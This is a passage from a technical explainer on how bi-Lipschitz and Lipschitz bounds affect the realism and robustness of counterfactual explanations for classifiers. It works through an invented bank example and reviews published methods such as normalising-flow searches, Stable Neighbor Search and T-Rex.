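The same reasoning with plus signs gives an upper bound of (1 + c)·|x − z|. The skip connection carries the difference between x and z forward, and g can't cancel it because g's outputs at the two points differ by at most c·|x − z|. The block also has an inverse, so x can be recovered from the output y by repeating x ← y − g(x). Each step multiplies the error by at most c.

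The condition c < 1 is essential because g(x) = −x has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and makes the block send every input to zero. Smith and colleagues give the lower bound as 1/(1 + c) in an appendix, which is too high. With g(x) = −0.5x, the block halves every distance, which matches the bound 1 − c = 0.5, whereas 1/(1 + c) is two thirds.

These bounds multiply from block to block, so they soon become loose. Four blocks with c = 0.5 guarantee only that distances change by a factor between 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 and 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06. In one small example, van Amersfoort and colleagues use four blocks with c = 0.95, which lowers the guaranteed minimum to 0.05⁴, or about six millionths. A real network may preserve distances much better, but under this guarantee the features of (0, 0) and (5, −5) could be practically identical.

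Kinoshita and Toyoizumi avoid the multiplication by controlling the whole map at once. They start from a neural network G whose output is a convex function of its input, so its slope never decreases along any straight line. The engineer chooses the minimum stretch α and a number γ that sets how much further the map may stretch. The calculation then has three steps.

1. Add a quadratic term to the network, giving F(y) = G(y) + |y|²/(2γ).
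2. For the input x, find the y that maximises y·x − F(y), and call it y*(x).
3. Output y*(x) + αx.

The resulting map scales every distance by a factor between α and α + γ. The quadratic term makes F curve by at least 1/γ in every direction, so y* moves by at most γ for each unit that x moves. Because F is convex, y* never moves in a direction opposed to the movement of x, so it cannot cancel the αx added at the end.

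A one-dimensional example shows how training determines the slope within these limits. Let α = γ = 0.5 and G(y) = q·y²/2, where q ≥ 0 is learned. The maximum is at y = x/(q + 2), so the output is 0.5x + x/(q + 2). Its slope is 1 when q = 0 and 0.75 when q = 2, and it approaches 0.5 as q grows. With two features, a and b, G could be flat along a and curve sharply along b, which would bring the map as close as desired to (a, 0.5b).

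Kinoshita and Toyoizumi tested how close different methods could get to the maximum slope they were allowed. The target function had a sudden jump, so the best fit was as steep as the limit allowed. With a limit of 5, spectral normalisation reached 80% of the limit and their own method reached 100%. With a limit of 50, the figures were 32.5% and 99.9%. These tests concern the upper bound and used simple functions of one variable.

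Direct control has its own drawbacks. The network must solve the optimisation problem in step 2 for every input, and training must also compute gradients through it. The map must be the gradient of a convex function, which excludes many useful maps, such as a quarter turn of the plane. It also cannot represent y = −x, because in one dimension it always increases with x, although Kinoshita and Toyoizumi criticise invertible residual networks for the same limitation.

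### Whether the bounds make a practical difference

The usual test of these features measures how well a network trained on one set of pictures can detect unfamiliar ones. The standard measure, AUROC, is the probability that the network's output is more uncertain for a random unfamiliar picture than for a random familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

van Amersfoort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on photographs of house numbers. One Gaussian process method scored 0.959 with a feature map meant to be bi-Lipschitz and 0.498 without it. Another scored 0.958 and 0.876. However, the unconstrained versions used VGG-19, an older network without skip connections, so the comparison changes the architecture as well as the constraint. An ordinary wide residual network with neither the constraint nor a Gaussian process scored 0.932. The constrained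 method's advantage over that network is much smaller, and it came with a fall in accuracy from 96.2% to 95.6%.

The same paper includes a test on tabular data, which is closer to the bank's problem. The task was to predict how a treatment would affect infants in a health programme, using about 750 records. When the model passed a random 10% of cases to an expert, its average error on the rest was 0.91. When it passed the expert the 10% it was least certain about, the error was 0.48. The uncertainty estimates were clearly useful, but the experiment had no version without the constraint, so it doesn't show how much the bounds contributed.

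Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024) make a more direct comparison in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*. They report that spectral normalisation has minimal impact on their method when the network already has skip connections. This weakens the case for adding the constraint to a modern residual network, though they too measured the detection of unfamiliar pictures, not the quality of counterfactuals.

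The image networks in this literature usually aren't bi-Lipschitz. They reduce the image to fewer dimensions, and no map that does this can satisfy the lower bound. Researchers also tend to set the limit on g between 3 and 6, where the argument for a lower bound no longer applies. Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose about 3 because it was the lowest value that kept accuracy high.

Smith and colleagues offer another explanation for why such networks still work. They separate a picture's low frequencies, which carry its broad shapes, from its high frequencies, which carry fine detail. Shrinking a picture mainly destroys the fine detail. They prove that, under certain conditions, a block with c below 1 preserves differences between the broad shapes.

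Steger and colleagues then tested the key step in the proof, that g reduces low-frequency differences, on pairs of FashionMNIST pictures. With a limit below 1, it held for every pair in all four blocks they examined. With no limit, it still held for every pair in three of the blocks and for 86% of pairs in the fourth. Ordinary training seems to produce most of this behaviour by itself, which may be why they found so little difference.

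A counterfactual search is a harsher test than a collection of natural pictures. Smith and colleagues searched for pairs of distant pictures with nearly the same output and found some. An optimiser looking for a low-loss counterfactual could exploit the same weakness. Filtering out the fine detail after every block prevented collapse between pictures that differed in their broad shapes but greatly reduced accuracy.

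Counterfactuals start from a real record and stay close to it, so a useful check has to detect small departures from the data. Steger and colleagues tested the method from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, which measures how densely the training data fill the region around an input's features. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the method identified pictures of textures as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.892 for the network's own confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, it scored only 0.541 on Tiny ImageNet, whose pictures are much more like the training data, compared with 0.828 for the network's own confidence.

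On FashionMNIST, replacing a gradient penalty with Kinoshita and Toyoizumi's direct construction raised the AUROC from 0.862 to 0.896 for handwritten digits and from 0.900 to 0.964 for letters, while accuracy rose by one percentage point. However, the experiment set α to 0, so the improvement cannot be due to a minimum stretch chosen in advance. In a smaller, two-dimensional example, raising α from 0 to 2 did make the region where the model was certain fit more tightly around the data.

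A bi-Lipschitz feature map does not constrain the final step of the classifier. For example, the sensitive score a + 10b is still a linear function of the features (a, 0.5b), with weights 1 and 20. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, found the same in trained models. When they kept the features fixed and changed only the final classifier, the counterfactuals changed while predictive performance stayed largely the same. They attribute the differences to how close the decision boundary is and whether there are real data near the place where the decision changes.

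### Searching in the coordinates of an invertible map

An invertible map also allows a search outside the original feature space. Altmeyer and colleagues generalize Wachter's problem this way. The computer searches for a code u', converts it into an input, and evaluates the classifier and the penalties on that input. If the conversion leaves the code unchanged, this is the ordinary search. With a different conversion, a short step in the code may follow the data more closely than a short step in the features.

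Let φ turn an input into its code, and let φ⁻¹ turn the code back into an input. If the search moves the code by a distance s, the bi-Lipschitz condition gives

α·|x' − x| ≤ s ≤ β·|x' − x|,

and therefore

s/β ≤ |x' − x| ≤ s/α.

With α = 0.5 and β = 1, a step of 1 in the code changes the input by at least 1 and at most 2. The lower bound on φ prevents a small step in the code from causing a huge change in the input.

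Pawelczyk and colleagues' limit of L·r for an L-Lipschitz generator is a one-sided version of this result. If a counterfactual method and an attack share a generator, start from the same code and move it by r₁ and r₂ respectively, the inputs they produce are therefore at most L·(r₁ + r₂) apart. This bound doesn't show that either input is realistic.

A counterfactual search that keeps codes close relies on similar codes producing similar pictures, which requires a lower Lipschitz bound on the encoder or an upper bound on the decoder. *Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation* (2025) instead tries to bound the encoder from above. Its model encodes pictures of galaxies and changes their class in the coordinates of an invertible network. A penalty on the distribution of the codes is meant to keep the encoder Lipschitz continuous, and the paper argues that minimising the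 distance between two pictures then translates into minimising the distance between their codes. An upper bound on the encoder does ensure that similar pictures have similar codes, but it doesn't ensure the converse. Matching a distribution also doesn't guarantee any particular Lipschitz constant.

*Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2022) uses a normalising flow for the conversion. A flow is an invertible neural network that learns to turn random numbers from a simple distribution, usually a normal one, into realistic data. It is designed to be a diffeomorphism, which is a smooth map with a smooth inverse. The method takes an existing classifier and a trained flow, and works as follows.

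1. Convert the input x into its code u.
2. Calculate how the target class's probability changes with each number in the code.
3. Move the code a small step in the direction that raises this probability fastest.
4. Convert the new code back into an input, and return it if the classifier is confident enough. Otherwise, repeat from step 2.

Searching in the code instead of the original features changes the search direction. Let J be the Jacobian of φ⁻¹, the matrix that gives the change in each feature for a small change in each number of the code. A gradient step in the original features moves x along ∇f, while a gradient step in the code moves it along J·Jᵀ·∇f.

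In the bank example, suppose φ leaves a unchanged and multiplies b by 50, so that both coordinates vary by about one unit in the data. Its inverse multiplies the second coordinate by 0.02. The sensitive classifier's gradient is (1, 10) in terms of a and b, and J·Jᵀ multiplies its second component by 0.02² = 0.0004. The search therefore moves along (1, 0.004), almost parallel to the line of customers.

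The refused applicant at (−1, −1) now gets the counterfactual (−0.035, −0.042), which is only 0.3 standard deviations off the line. The sensitive classifier and its decision boundary haven't changed. The search finds a different point on that boundary because a step away from the line counts as fifty times longer when distance is measured in the code.

Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume the data fill a thin layer around a surface with fewer dimensions, and that the flow fits the data well. As the layer's thickness approaches zero, the part of J·Jᵀ that allows movement out of the layer also approaches zero. They prove a similar result for autoencoders and generative adversarial networks, which are generators that usually have shorter codes. This result requires stronger assumptions, including that the generator can produce the whole surface on which the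 data lie.

These other generators need less memory, which matters for large pictures because every layer of a flow must hold as many numbers as the picture. But an autoencoder can lose information, and the second kind of generator has no built-in way to find the code of a given picture, so the computer has to search for it and may fail.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested flows on handwritten digits, celebrity faces and chest X-rays, and on a regression task. In one example, an ordinary gradient search and the flow-based search both made the classifier about 99% confident that a dark-haired person was blond. The ordinary search only added noise, while the flow-based search changed the hair. Across the face data, the two methods changed the pixels by similar distances, but the ordinary search's adversarial examples moved much further in the flow's code.

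That difference in the code arises partly because one method searched there and the other didn't. Simple classifiers that played no part in the search provide better evidence. The flow-based counterfactuals changed these classifiers' decisions too, while the adversarial examples did not carry over in the same way. The counterfactuals also resembled real pictures of the target class. The experiments support searching in a flow's coordinates, but they don't isolate the effect of a bi-Lipschitz bound.

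### How tight bounds can reduce realism

The bank's result depended on stretching b fifty times as much as a. A tight bi-Lipschitz bound would forbid this. If φ keeps a and multiplies b by β, then α is 1 and the sensitive classifier gives the following counterfactuals:

| β | Position along the line, a | Standard deviations off the line | Distance from the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.400 | 7.0 | 0.14 |
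| 5 | −1.131 | 5.7 | 0.30 |
| 10 | −0.707 | 3.5 | 0.71 |
| 50 | −0.054 | 0.3 | 1.36 |

At β = 1, the map preserves every distance and the search returns the original, unrealistic answer. As β rises, the counterfactual becomes more realistic, but the length of a step in the code becomes a less accurate measure of the change in the input. Dombrowski and colleagues' theorem has the same consequence, because as the layer of data becomes thinner, a flow can completely suppress movement out of it only if β grows without limit.

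Some methods correct for the uneven stretching by measuring each step in the code by its effect on the input. A small step du changes the input by J·du, so its squared length becomes duᵀ·Jᵀ·J·du. Mathematicians call a measure of length that varies from place to place in this way a Riemannian metric. Under this measure, the steepest step changes the input along

J·(Jᵀ·J)⁻¹·Jᵀ·∇f.

If the code is shorter than the input, this formula removes the part of the gradient that the generator cannot reproduce. For a generator that produces only points on the bank's line, it removes the b component and leaves a step along the line. But if J is square and invertible, the matrices cancel and the step is ∇f. Applying the correction to the bank's flow would therefore undo the benefit of the new coordinates and bring back the point 7 standard deviations off the line.

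Pegios, Feragen and colleagues proposed a Riemannian method for counterfactuals in 2024 and tested it on tabular data. They measure steps through a generator's decoder and through the classifier. They argue that equal steps in the code can produce very unequal changes in the data, so ignoring the decoder leads to unnatural paths. A generator whose minimum and maximum stretches are nearly equal would need little such correction.

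The lower bound α can also conflict with the shape of the data. A normal distribution is one connected cloud, with most of its probability near the centre, while the bank's customers form two groups with a gap of 2.23 between them. To turn the cloud into two equal groups, φ⁻¹ must pull its centre apart. But φ⁻¹ can stretch distances by at most 1/α, so the codes that produce the gap fill an interval at least 2.23α wide. If the codes have a standard normal distribution, the smallest possible share of generated customers in the gap is:

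| α | Maximum stretch of φ⁻¹ | Generated customers in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | at least 73% |
| 0.1 | 10 | at least 9% |
| 0.01 | 100 | at least 0.9% |

The same limits hold in any number of dimensions, by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. A flow with α = 1 would therefore generate most of its customers in a region where the real bank has none. With α = 0.01, it generates few there, but a step of about 0.02 in the code can then move an applicant across the whole gap.

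One way around this is to give each class its own cluster of codes. The galaxy model does this with an invertible network that maps the codes to a mixture of normal distributions. To make a counterfactual, the model moves a code across the boundary between two clusters, applies the inverse of the network and decodes the result. Because the clusters are already separate, the network doesn't have to split a single distribution into several.

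ECINN, which Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent proposed in 2021, avoids an iterative search with a similar arrangement. The classifier is itself an invertible network with a cluster of codes for each class. The method encodes an image, adds a multiple of the difference between the average codes of the two classes, and runs the network backwards. This takes about as long as two evaluations of the network, whereas some other methods need a thousand or more.

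If the bank used *a* as its code, with clusters centred on −1.414 and 1.414, the applicant at (−1, −1) would start at the centre of the refused cluster. Adding half the difference between the centres would move the applicant to (0, 0), on the boundary, and adding all of it would move them to (1, 1), the position of a typical approved customer. However, ECINN explains only its own invertible classifier, so a bank that already uses another model would have to replace it.

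### Applying both bounds to the advice itself

At least one study, *Optimal transport group counterfactual explanations* (Valero-Leal, Bischl and colleagues, 2026), imposes a bi-Lipschitz bound on the rule that turns each person's record x into the recommended counterfactual x'. This single rule is meant to serve a whole group and to work for new members without another search.

The lower bound is meant to stop separate searches from sending different people to the same place. In the paper's example, a search recommends the nearest affordable house to every buyer in a group, although there aren't enough such houses for everyone. An upper Lipschitz bound cannot prevent this, because a rule that sends everyone to one point satisfies it.

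The smooth bank has a similar problem. Its refused customers have values of a between −1.71 and −1.11, and each one's nearest counterfactual has a = 0 and the same b. Two customers who differ only in a therefore receive the same x', however large that difference is. If the rule may shrink distances by at most a factor of k, then k = 1 forces everyone to move by the same amount. The customer furthest from the boundary has to move 1.71, so everyone does, and the applicant at (−1, −1) ends at a = 0.3 instead of 0. With k = 2, the rule may halve the differences along a, and the same applicant ends at a = 0.15.

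Under this bound, most people go further than they individually need to. In return, their counterfactuals stay distinct and usually have a margin.

The lower bound also makes the optimisation harder. Suppose two people's counterfactuals must be at least 1 apart. One solution puts the first person on the left and the second on the right, and another swaps them. Both satisfy the bound, but their average violates it by putting the two people at the same point. The problem is therefore not convex, and a solver can stop at a local optimum that is not the best solution.

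Valero-Leal and colleagues restore convexity with a rule of the form x' = Ax + b, where b is now a list of constants and A is a symmetric matrix that never reverses a direction. The eigenvalues of A are the factors by which it stretches its main directions. The bi-Lipschitz condition then requires only that each eigenvalue lie between 1/k and K, the largest permitted stretch.

They tested these rules on logistic regression models for 15 datasets, with 20 groups of people or objects in each. The model had to assign every counterfactual the desired class with a probability above 0.8. They also optimised each member's counterfactual individually under the same bi-Lipschitz limits. With the limits almost at 1, individual optimisation failed to converge in about 35% of cases. When it did converge, it found counterfactuals closer to the originals than the shared rules did, but took about 1,000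 times as long. The distance between the original group and its counterfactuals was about 30% greater with the shared rules than with separate Wachter searches.

The upper limit was often redundant because neighbouring points tended to move in parallel without it, so the lower limit had most of the effect. This is expected for a linear classifier, because moving each point straight to a flat boundary never increases the distance between two points but can reduce it to zero.

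Validity was also higher when the rule distorted the group less, and one rule, which scales every direction equally, produced valid counterfactuals almost every time. Valero-Leal and colleagues explain that preserving the group's shape pushes many of its members further past the boundary. This is direct evidence that the lower bound helps, but they mainly measured cost, distortion and validity, not whether the counterfactuals resembled real members of the desired class.

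Their result on preserving density doesn't fill this gap. They prove that if x has density P(x) in the original group, the density at x' in the group of counterfactuals is at least P(x)/K^d and at most k^d·P(x), where d is the number of features. This compares the group before and after the change, without involving the real customers of the desired class. The bounds also widen quickly with more features. With K = k = 2 and ten features, the density may change by a factor of up to 1,024 in either direction.

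In the sensitive bank example, a rule can preserve a group's shape exactly and still produce unrealistic advice for everyone. Suppose the lowest score among the refused customers is −2.2. With K = k = 1, the rule that changes customers least moves each of them by 2.2 × (1, 10)/101, or about (0.02, 0.22) in (a, b). Distances within the group stay the same, but the counterfactuals are centred about 11 standard deviations off the line.

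## Keeping a counterfactual valid when the input or the model changes

A rule with bi-Lipschitz limits must give similar people similar advice. Most methods instead search for each person's x' separately, so two nearly identical applicants can get very different advice, even when the score is 1-Lipschitz.

### Similar people with different advice

Suppose a classifier has one feature, u, and the score f(u) = |u| − 1, so it refuses everyone between −1 and 1. The slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so the score's Lipschitz constant L is 1, and the absolute value of the score is the distance to the nearest boundary. The nearest counterfactual is 1 for an input of 0.01 and −1 for an input of −0.01. The inputs are 0.02 apart and the counterfactuals are 2 apart, which is 100 times as far. This factor rises to 1,000 for inputs of 0.001 and −0.001 and grows without limit as the inputs approach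 zero, so the rule that sends u to its counterfactual has no finite Lipschitz constant. Fokkema and colleagues' nearly identical photographs, which needed opposite corrections, show the same jump.

The bound on the score limits the length of the gradient but not how fast it turns. Because this score measures distance, the formula x' = x − f(x)·∇f(x) gives the nearest counterfactual. Suppose the gradient is never longer than 1 and changes by at most M for each unit of distance between inputs. Then, for two inputs x and z with counterfactuals x' and z',

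|x' − z'| ≤ |x − z| + |f(x) − f(z)| + |f(z)|·|∇f(x) − ∇f(z)| ≤ (2 + M·|f(z)|)·|x − z|.

Similar people therefore get similar advice if each has a single nearest boundary point and M is not too large. At u = 0 there are two nearest boundary points, and the gradient jumps from −1 to 1, so no finite M exists. For the smooth bank, the gradient never changes direction, so M is 0. The inequality then allows a factor of up to 2, although the true factor is never above 1.

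Most classifiers lie between these extremes. Suppose a bank refused everyone inside a circle of radius 1 and approved everyone outside it. Each refused applicant's shortest path to approval runs straight away from the centre. Two nearby applicants at the same distance from the centre therefore end up further apart, by a factor of 2 if they start halfway to the edge and 100 if they start 0.01 from the centre. This would not happen if the bank instead approved everyone inside the circle, because the approved region would be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every refused applicant has a single nearest point in a closed convex region, and these points are never further apart than the applicants. A neural network's approved region need not be convex, so a designer who wants to treat similar applicants similarly may do better to return several counterfactuals.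 In the one-feature example, both people could then learn about the counterfactuals at 1 and −1.

### Advice that people follow imprecisely

Even good advice is hard to follow exactly. Suppose a person aims for x' but ends up at z, at most a distance r away. Then

f(z) ≥ f(x') − L·|z − x'| ≥ f(x') − L·r.

If the score at x' is at least L·r, the decision stays favourable at every point within distance r of x'. A counterfactual exactly on the boundary has no such guarantee.

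For the smooth bank, L = 1, so a margin of 0.2 guarantees that the counterfactual stays valid within a radius of 0.2. For the sensitive bank, L = 10.05, and the same margin guarantees this only within a radius of about 0.02. One standard deviation of income is £10,000, so the smooth bank's applicant can miss the income target by £2,000 and still get the loan. The sensitive bank's applicant is guaranteed the loan only if the shortfall is about £200 or less.

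For any classifier, protecting a radius of r around x' adds at least r to the distance from x. If every point within r of x' gets the loan, so does the point r closer to x on the line between them. That point is at least as far from x as the nearest counterfactual, so x' is at least r further away than the nearest counterfactual. For a linear score, the extra distance is exactly r. Protecting a radius of 0.2 therefore raises the distance for the applicant at (−1, −1) from 1.414 to 1.614 under the smooth classifier, and from 0.141 to 0.341 under the sensitive one.

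The smooth classifier's counterfactual remains realistic with the extra distance, because it stays on the line where income equals savings and moves towards the approved customers. The sensitive classifier's counterfactual becomes less realistic, moving from 7 to 17 standard deviations off the line. When a counterfactual is already unrealistic, a margin makes it more reliable by moving it further in the same direction.

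The most harmful error for a linear score is always a step straight back towards the boundary, but finding it for a curved score takes a computer search. *Structure-Aware Robust Counterfactual Explanations via Conditional Gaussian Network Classifiers* (Liao, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) does this search for a classifier that models the approved and refused classes separately. Within each class, every feature follows a normal distribution whose mean may depend linearly on other features, as savings might depend on income. The score compares how probable x is under each class, weighted by how common the class is.

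Liao and colleagues want the nearest x' that keeps the desired decision under every error up to a chosen size. They measure distances and errors relative to the spread of the refused class, so a step off the line of customers counts for more than an equal step along it. Since there are infinitely many possible errors, the search builds up a list:

1. Find the nearest x' that gets the desired decision under every error on the list. At the start, the list contains only "no error".
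2. Find the permitted error that lowers the score at x' the most.
3. If the score is still high enough, to within a tolerance ε, stop. Otherwise, add this error to the list and return to step 1.

This search ends because the score has a Lipschitz constant, G. Suppose an error takes the score of one x' more than ε below the threshold. The next x' has to pass with that same error, so its score under that error must be more than ε higher. It must therefore lie more than ε/G from the previous x', and by the same reasoning from every earlier attempt. Only finitely many such points fit into a bounded region. The region has to be bounded for G to exist, because the score is quadratic and its slope would otherwise grow without limit.

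For a region of radius R with n features, the search takes at most (2RG/ε + 1)ⁿ rounds. Liao and colleagues give a limit of (RG/ε)ⁿ, which is too low because a line of length 2R can hold 2RG/ε + 1 points spaced ε/G apart. With R = 3, G = 10, ε = 0.001 and eight features, the corrected limit is about 10³⁸, so the theorem guarantees that the search ends, but not within a practical number of rounds.

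The search was fast when Liao and colleagues ran it 25 times in each setting on data about banknotes, diabetes and radar signals. On the diabetes data, which have eight features, solving the quadratic problem directly took about two rounds and less than a tenth of a second. They also replaced products of features with linear approximations so that they could use a mixed-integer solver. With the most detailed model of the diabetes data and the larger error size, this took 872 seconds on average instead of 0.07, and the search is no longer guaranteed to end. The direct method failed in two of the 25 runs on the radar data, which exceeded an hour, when the model included links between features.

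This method requires a particular kind of classifier, and it uses the Lipschitz constant only in the proof, not to train a smoother classifier. Protection adds at least the chosen error size to the distance, and Liao and colleagues don't report how much more it added in their tests. They warn that x' may fall where there are few real records if the two classes are well separated, as the classes are in the invented bank.

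### When the bank retrains its classifier

Retraining on slightly different data, or from different random starting weights, produces a somewhat different score. For the invented bank, retraining could produce any score a + k·b that fits its customers, with k between about −22 and 22. The sensitive classifier's nearest counterfactual, at a = −1.400 and b = 0.140, remains valid only if the new k is at least 10. If all values in the range were equally likely, this would happen about 27% of the time. Moving x' further out to protect a radius of 0.2 would raise this to about 41%. A point on the line with a = 0.2 and b = 0 scores 0.2 for every k, so it always remains valid.

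Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, studied counterfactuals when many models fit the data about equally well. They compared the nearest counterfactuals with counterfactuals restricted to regions where real data occur. With one fixed classifier, the restricted counterfactuals can never be closer to the input, because they are chosen from fewer points. On real data, they were more likely to remain valid under a different model. Someone who has already followed the advice may have to do more under a new model, and the paper calls this extra effort the "cost of negative surprise".

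They also state that, with a perfect generator of realistic records, the realistic counterfactual is at most twice as far away as the nearest one. The sensitive bank appears to be a counterexample, because its nearest counterfactual is 0.141 away and the nearest one on the line of customers is 1.414 away, ten times as far.

### Why a longer step is not always safer

One counterfactual can be further from x than another and still be closer to a boundary. This can't happen with a linear classifier if x' moves straight across the boundary, but a neural network can have several boundaries. Suppose a classifier's score is 0.5 − |u − 1.5|, so it approves only inputs between 1 and 2. For someone at 0, moving to 1.5 gives a margin of 0.5. Moving to 1.9 is a larger change but gives a margin of only 0.1.

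In *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) prove that this can happen in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. If the network has two different boundaries, and the points on them nearest to x meet a certain condition, then another point exists that is at least as far from the first boundary as x is but lies exactly on the second. They also prove that if no such point exists, the two boundaries are the same, as in a linear classifier.

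Their experiments support this. They trained a base network on each of six tabular datasets, then retrained it 100 times with one record missing and 100 times with different random starting weights. On German Credit, two versions of the nearest-counterfactual search produced counterfactuals at average distances of 1.33 and 4.49 from the original inputs, yet new starting weights invalidated 56% of the counterfactuals from each. Across five search methods, distance explained 17% of the variation in invalidation on one dataset and 6% or less on the others.

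Black and colleagues instead propose averaging the gradient of the network's predicted probability over a set of points around x'. Near a boundary, a ReLU network's gradient is perpendicular to the boundary or to its extension, so a small change in this average after retraining suggests that the boundary has hardly moved. Suppose that retraining changes only the last layer's weights w, by at most Δ. Let h(x) be the output of the second-to-last layer, and let K be the Lipschitz constant of h around x'. Then the average changes by at most K times a quantity that depends on the old and new weights and on the network's confidence.

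The theorem supports choosing points with a low K only indirectly, because it limits the change in a gradient, not the chance that x' becomes invalid. The quantity that multiplies K is also at least |w|/2, so the bound stays positive even if retraining changes nothing. When only w changes, the score at x' changes by at most Δ·|h(x')|, so a margin of that size is enough to keep x' valid, without any Lipschitz constant.

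### Stable Neighbor Search

From this theorem, Black and colleagues develop a search for counterfactuals where the existing network is confident and locally smooth. It leaves the network itself unchanged. The method simplifies an ideal objective until a computer can optimise it quickly:

1. Start from a counterfactual found by any other method, and search within a fixed distance of it for a point that gets the same decision.
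2. Ideally, choose the point that maximises σ(x') − K, where σ(x') is the probability of the desired class and K is now the Lipschitz constant of that probability around x'.
3. To estimate K, take the steepest gradient on the straight line from the zero vector, a record with every feature at zero, to x'.
4. Optimising a gradient requires second derivatives, which are expensive, so consider only the slope along the line.
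5. Replace the penalty on this slope with a reward for the area under the probability curve, and maximise

∫₀¹ σ(t·x') dt.

In practice, they add up the probability at ten points on the line.

The last replacement can reverse the preference for smoothness. If the probability rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the line, the area is 0.5. If it jumps from 0 to 1 a twentieth of the way along, the area is 0.95, although the slope is far steeper. The result also depends on what a record of zeros means, which changes with how an engineer scales the data. Good results from this search are therefore weak evidence that a low Lipschitz constant protects a counterfactual.

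The results are strong. The table compares the nearest counterfactual with the result of applying Stable Neighbor Search to it, and with a method that searches among the codes of a generator. For each, it shows how many counterfactuals became invalid when the network started from different random weights, and the average Euclidean distance from x.

| Dataset | Nearest: invalid | Stable Neighbor: invalid | Generator: invalid | Nearest: distance | Stable Neighbor: distance | Generator: distance |
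|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 56% | 6% | 35% | 4.49 | 6.23 | 7.15 |
| Seizure recordings | 77% | 13% | 11% | 8.23 | 9.60 | 13.66 |
| Fetal heart recordings | 49% | 0% | 6% | 0.06 | 0.21 | 1.07 |
| Warfarin doses | 30% | 0% | 1% | 0.54 | 0.90 | 2.62 |
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | 61% | 0% | 15% | 0.11 | 1.71 | 1.35 |
| Taiwanese credit | 72% | 4% | 20% | 2.65 | 4.68 | 4.24 |

The added distance varies widely. The counterfactuals were about 17% farther away on the seizure data, but more than 15 times as far away on HELOC. Removing a single training record also invalidated many of the nearest counterfactuals, including 55% on HELOC. After Stable Neighbor Search, none of those became invalid.

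### A measure with a probabilistic guarantee

Hamman and colleagues also look for points where the existing network is confident and smooth, but they examine a cloud of points around x'. Let m(x) be the current network's probability for the desired class, so that 0.5 is the threshold. They draw k random points xᵢ from a normal distribution centred on x', with variance σ² for each feature. Their measure, which they call Stability, is

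R(x') = average over i of [m(xᵢ) − γ·|x' − xᵢ|],

where γ is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constants of all the networks that retraining could produce.

The reasoning has two steps. Let M be the new network. Because M has a Lipschitz constant of at most γ, its output at x' is at least M(xᵢ) − γ·|x' − xᵢ| for every point in the cloud, and therefore at least the average of these values. The old network's outputs can then replace the new network's, provided that the two have similar averages over the cloud. If γₘ is the old network's Lipschitz constant, the result is

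probability that M(x') ≥ R(x') − ε is at least 1 − exp(−k·ε² / (8·(γ + γₘ)²·σ²)).

Suppose that both Lipschitz constants are 1, σ is 0.1, k is 1,000 and ε is 0.05. With two features, the average distance from x' to the cloud is about 0.125. If the old network's average output is 0.9, R is 0.775, and the new network's output is at least 0.725 with a probability of at least 99.96%. The measure becomes harder to satisfy as the number of features grows. With 20 features, the average distance is about 0.44, so this lower bound on the output falls to about 0.41, below the threshold.

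The guarantee depends on how retraining can change the model. Hamman and colleagues assume that the new networks' outputs average out to the old network's output at every point, and that these outputs vary little where there are real data. This "naturally-occurring" model change, as they call it, allows large changes in the weights as long as decisions on real data stay much the same. That fits the hypothetical bank better than a limit on changes in the weights would.

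The theorem also requires that, for every possible new network, the average output over the cloud differs from the old network's by less than ε/2. The guarantee depends heavily on this assumption, because drawing more points makes the stated probability approach 1 but doesn't make the networks more alike. If the cloud shrinks to the single point x', the assumption becomes that the new network's output at x' hardly differs from the old one's, which is nearly what the theorem is meant to establish. Hamman and colleagues also prove that no counterfactual is safe from a deliberately targeted change, because someone could build a model that agrees with the old one almost everywhere but rejects x'.

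Since γ is usually unknown, a practical version replaces γ·|x' − xᵢ| with the observable difference in outputs, |m(x') − m(xᵢ)|. A neighbour with a higher output than x' then contributes m(x'), while one with a lower output contributes m(x') minus twice the difference. If m(x') is 0.9 and two neighbours have outputs of 0.95 and 0.7, they contribute 0.9 and 0.5, for an average of 0.7. This version is easy to compute but has no guarantee.

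Hamman and colleagues use this measure in two algorithms. T-Rex:I starts from any counterfactual and adjusts it to increase the measure until it passes a chosen threshold. T-Rex:NN goes through the nearest training records of the desired class and returns the first one that passes the threshold. Both select x' for an existing network. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that remained valid in 50 networks with new starting weights, the Euclidean distance, and a realism score, which is the average of 1 for each ordinary point and −1 for each outlier.

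| Method | HELOC: valid | HELOC: distance | HELOC: realism | Fetal heart: valid | Fetal heart: distance | Fetal heart: realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | 13.5% | 0.11 | 0.75 | 19.7% | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| T-Rex:I | 98.5% | 0.29 | 0.68 | 100% | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Stable Neighbor Search | 97.9% | 0.31 | 0.64 | 100% | 1.07 | −1.00 |
| Nearest training record | 51.1% | 0.56 | 0.80 | 70.5% | 0.15 | 1.00 |
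| T-Rex:NN | 84.0% | 0.77 | 0.92 | 100% | 1.00 | −0.33 |

T-Rex:I matched the reliability of Stable Neighbor Search with smaller changes to the input, especially on the fetal heart data, where the outlier detector flagged every point that Stable Neighbor Search returned. Realism alone did not ensure validity. On HELOC, the nearest training record of the desired class stayed valid only about half the time after the model changed. Real records can also be unusual. T-Rex:NN returns only real records, yet the detector flagged about two thirds of those it returned on the fetal heart data.

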